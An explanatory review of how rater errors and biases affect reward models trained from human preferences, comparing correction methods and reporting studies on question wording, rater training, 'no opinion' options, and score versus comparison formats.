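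One explanation is that the flat ends of the curve make training ignore examples that strongly contradict what the model has learned, much as assuming a fixed error rate does. These examples may be mislabelled, but they may also be difficult ones that the model needs. When votes on two answers conflict, KTO with equal weights moves towards the majority's choice, so it will learn any bias that most raters share.

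### Which errors each method can correct

| Method | What it can correct | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| β set by the judged bias of each choice (Horter and colleagues) | A bias that most raters share | The judge misses the bias or mistakes a taste for one |
| β set by the difficulty of the question (Singhal and colleagues) | Errors concentrated on hard questions | Raters make the same error on easy questions |
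| Fixed share of random answers (Christiano and colleagues) | Slips on obvious questions | Errors lean towards one kind of answer |
| Corrected penalty for reversed votes (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Gaps that random errors have shrunk | Errors lean towards one kind of answer, and the correction enlarges them |
| A distribution of rewards (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Overconfidence about answers with conflicting votes | Everyone shares the bias |
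| KTO (Ethayarajh and colleagues) | The influence of a few contradictory labels | Most raters share the bias |

Only the first two methods use information about which votes are likely to be wrong, and only the first can overturn a majority on a question without using data from other questions. Those corrections come from the judge, so they can't be more reliable than the judge's own judgments.

### Results with real raters

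None of these studies measured a bias in a group of raters, corrected their votes for it and then checked the reward model against known answers. Shejole and colleagues came closest with their work on faces, which used people's actual ages as an independent standard, but estimating each rater's reliability barely helped. The jailbreak test also used real votes and a standard other than raters' approval, and it showed a larger gain. But it scored only the reward models, without training a chatbot on them, and the conflict came from two sets of instructions that a developer could simply have recorded.

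An alternative is to look for the votes that do the most damage. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) analyses rater bias in reward models using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model. The paper suggests judging non-experts' votes against feedback from experts. This could expose a bias that all the non-experts share, provided the experts don't share it too.

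It may also be better to correct bad demonstrations than to weight feedback by its estimated quality. A lower β can reduce a bad demonstration's influence, but it can't replace the demonstration with a good one. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied unreliable demonstrations and comparisons from small language models and from people working under time limits. They concluded that improving the demonstrations matters more in these conditions than training on preferences.

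## Can the way questions are put reduce the errors?

A designer can change the task instead of correcting votes afterwards, so that people make fewer errors or give answers that fit the formula the algorithm already assumes. The algorithm can then stay as it is.

### Making people fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with the delivery van from Knox and colleagues' experiment. People learned the rewards and then compared pairs of short drives. Under the usual model, they prefer the drive with the larger sum of rewards, while under the regret model, they prefer the one closer to the best possible play. The researchers tried three ways to move people towards one model or the other.

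In the first study, the screen showed each drive's score or its regret, and nobody told participants to use the number. The study tests only whether people can be influenced at all, since a designer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward function.

The second study trained people to calculate the quantity and had them practise on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12. The researchers also told the group trained on sums not to favour a van that merely looked likely to score more later. In the main task this group had to say which path had "the highest score so far", while an untrained control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"

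The third study changed only the question. The version for sums of reward was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the version for regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how many answers each model predicted correctly when used as a strict rule, without random error. "Better" means that the rewards learned from the changed group's answers led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's.

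| Change | Model | People (changed, control) | Answers predicted (control → changed) | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Sum | 39, 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Sum | 10, 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Sum | 10, 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
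| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Sum | 9, 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |

The evidence that rewording questions reduces errors is weak. The researchers' significance tests treat every answer as independent, although each person gave about 50. If two answers from the same person correlate at 0.1, the 10-point gain for sums has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 22-point gain from training would still be unlikely to be due to chance.

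Exclusions and different mixes of pairs make the groups harder to compare. The researchers dropped 33 of 60 people from the rewording study, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the training study, they dropped 9 of 19 from the control group, 9 of 19 from the group trained on sums and 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. In the first study, pairs in which one drive ended early made up 46% of those judged by the group that saw scores and 21% of those judged by the control group. Such pairs are often easy to predict because arriving earns $50, so the mix may explain part of the gain.

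The last column is the least certain, because the researchers judged it by eye from graphs. In the different game, training in regret seemed to improve the learned reward without making people's answers fit the regret model better. That is hard to explain except as chance or a change that the measure of fit doesn't capture. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a second game tired people out. The untrained group's answers also already fitted the regret model well, which left less room for improvement.

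### A better fit can produce a worse reward

The group trained on sums followed the usual model much more closely than the control group did, yet the usual model learned a worse reward from the trained group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the problem Knox and colleagues had found, which is that answers based on sums can't rule out a reward for driving around forever when both drives have the same number of moves. Only 72 of the 500 pairs contained a drive that ended early.

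The untrained people probably also considered where the van was heading. This is an error under the usual model, but it meant that their votes contained information about the destination. Training removed both the error and the information. A designer who wants people to follow a formula therefore has to check that the reward could be identified from answers that follow it perfectly.

### Reporting a preference or replacing it

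Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people turn their reward functions into answers, without changing the reward functions themselves. This makes sense in principle when people are asked to compare sums of reward. Someone who says that a van has earned less so far, although it is heading the right way, has reported the rewards honestly, and the algorithm can work out the value of the van's direction itself. The answer no longer shows which drive the person likes better, but the algorithm doesn't need that information.

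Participants trained on sums were asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better. Their average answer was 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). Those trained on regret averaged 6.3 when asked about their own rule. The participants trained on sums must often have given answers that didn't match their own opinion of the drives.

These experiments can't show whether training changes what people themselves want, because the researchers assigned all the rewards, including those in the second game. A better test would use something participants care about, give only some of them the training, and later have everyone choose between systems trained on each group's votes.

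The risk of replacing preferences is greater with chatbots, where nobody can calculate a score. Feedback on practice answers has to come from the trainer's opinion of which answer is better, so raters who learn to match it are learning the trainer's values. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) say in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that developers already tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. The paper describes RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, the work of deciding what a platform permits.

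Coaching respondents spoils a survey, which is meant to find out what they think, but moderators need coaching because their job is to apply the company's rules. Votes from coached raters can be good evidence of whether an answer follows the rules, but they are poor evidence of what people want. D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that current disclosure is too limited for outsiders to evaluate whose values a system reflects.

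Raters can also give answers that depart from their own preferences without being coached to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

### What survey researchers would change

D'Alonzo and colleagues find that RLHF falls short of survey standards on construct validity, which is whether a question measures what it is meant to, such as helpfulness rather than fluency. They find that it also falls short in defining the population the raters are meant to represent. They also criticise how developers combine the answers and what they conclude from them.

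One simple way to reduce guessing is to offer a "no opinion" option. Ghafouri and colleagues report that adding "I don't know" to a survey greatly changes the distribution of answers. Suppose 60% of raters have a view and choose answer A 73% of the time, while the rest guess. A gets 64% of the votes, and the fitted gap at β = 1 is 0.57. If everyone who would have guessed chooses "no opinion" instead, the remaining votes give the correct gap of 1.

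The "no opinion" option also attracts people who don't feel like reading two long answers. If people with only a slight preference use it as well, the remaining votes will exaggerate the gap between the answers. A developer should offer and record "no opinion" separately from "equally good", because "equally good" is evidence that the gap is close to zero.

Order effects are easier to deal with, because randomising which answer comes first takes no extra work. With an AI judge, a developer can also ask every question in both orders and record a tie if the choice changes. This doubles the number of questions, and a human judge might remember their first choice.

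Wording needs testing on people, because even specialists can guess wrong about its effects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the two new questions in their rewording study by a vote among themselves. In a follow-up with ten people per group, they added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would count luck as well as good decisions. The answers moved significantly towards the regret model, which ignores luck, but not significantly towards the model that counts it.

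### Scores or comparisons?

Results can depend on whether people are asked to score answers or compare them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both kinds of judgement for 500 pairs of chatbot answers. Some people scored single answers from 1 to 7, others compared the same answers in pairs, and the researchers combined the judgements of three people in each format. The two formats gave different results for almost 60% of pairs.

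The 60% figure exaggerates the conflict between the formats. They picked opposite winners in only 14% of pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. A different group of 13 people worked in each format, so the 60% also includes ordinary disagreement between people.

Bansal and colleagues' own data suggest that much of the disagreement between the two formats would have occurred with a single format. They checked how well a fourth person's comparisons matched the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. Scored the same way, the match between the two formats is 63.1%. The format probably does have some effect, because two verdicts by three people each should match better than one person matches a verdict.

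GPT-3.5, used as an AI judge, did both tasks on 42,000 pairs of answers. Its two judgments directly contradicted each other in 9% of the pairs, and in another 49% it judged the answers tied in one format only. It gave most answers a 5 or a 6, so two answers often got the same score.

Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models on GPT-3.5's judgements and used them to pick the best of 64 answers. Human judges compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. A randomly chosen answer won 33.9% of the time, the pick of the model trained on scores 39.2%, and the pick of the model trained on comparisons 45.1%. When people scored the answers instead, the two models' gains over a random answer were 5.0 and 4.3 points, a difference that chance could easily explain with 553 prompts. Comparisons therefore did better by one measure and about equally well by the other, which mildly supports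 developers' usual choice to use them.

Some interfaces combine ratings and comparisons. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) gave each of 360 people one of six interfaces for steering software that shortened news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. They recommend letting people sort several results into labelled boxes ranging from "Terrible" to "Excellent", with ties allowed. This records both the order of the results and roughly how far apart they are, which a single comparison can't do.

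Sorting took longer per round than comparing two results, but not longer per result. Ou and colleagues used different algorithms to process some kinds of feedback, although these had performed similarly in simulations. Ranking four answers yields six comparisons, but misreading one answer can make three of them wrong, so treating all six as independent would overstate the evidence.

### What a few repeated questions buy

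Lambert puts the cost of collecting human preference data at hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Repeating 200 questions in a set of 10,000 adds 2% to that cost. Suppose raters who see a pair again weeks later repeat their choice 80% of the time, while two different raters agree on the same pairs 63% of the time. If all raters wanted the same thing and were equally reliable, the two rates would be equal. With 200 independent observations of each, the 17-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

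The developer then knows that much of the disagreement is stable, but not what causes it. Raters may have different values, which may call for separate reward models, or they may read "helpful" differently, which calls for a clearer question. Asking some raters how they understood the criterion might settle which explanation is right.

Training raters costs more than rewording the questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid trained participants $7.50 and those in the rewording study $3.75, because people without the training needed about half as long. At their rate of $15 an hour, the training took about 15 minutes. This doubles the cost of a crowd worker who answers 50 questions, but adds little to the cost of a professional rater who stays for months.

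### Errors that better questions leave in place

A clearer question doesn't give raters knowledge they lack. Someone who can't read code will still judge a program by how convincing the explanation sounds, unless the task also lets them run it. A clearer question also doesn't correct false beliefs about the system, which is why Dandekar and colleagues want raters to see how it behaves before they vote. Offering a "no opinion" option, randomizing the order and repeating questions, however often, won't remove a preference for length that raters don't know they have. Telling them to ignore length might reduce it, but the developer would need answers of known quality to measure by how much. For preferences that raters construct as they answer, there may be no neutral wording.

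Changing the model first is often easier. In the training study's control group, the usual model predicted 53.7% of the answers and the regret model predicted 68.8%, a gain of 15 points without changing the task. Training people to use regret then added another 7 points. But the regret model takes more computation, which is one reason a designer might prefer to train people to use sums.

A designer can also ask two questions and use a separate formula for the answers to each. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the example of a lottery. People will say that winning is better than losing when asked about outcomes, but that buying the ticket was a mistake when asked about decisions. An algorithm that applied one formula to both sets of answers would have to treat some of them as errors. It could learn from both sets if each answer were labeled with the question that was asked.
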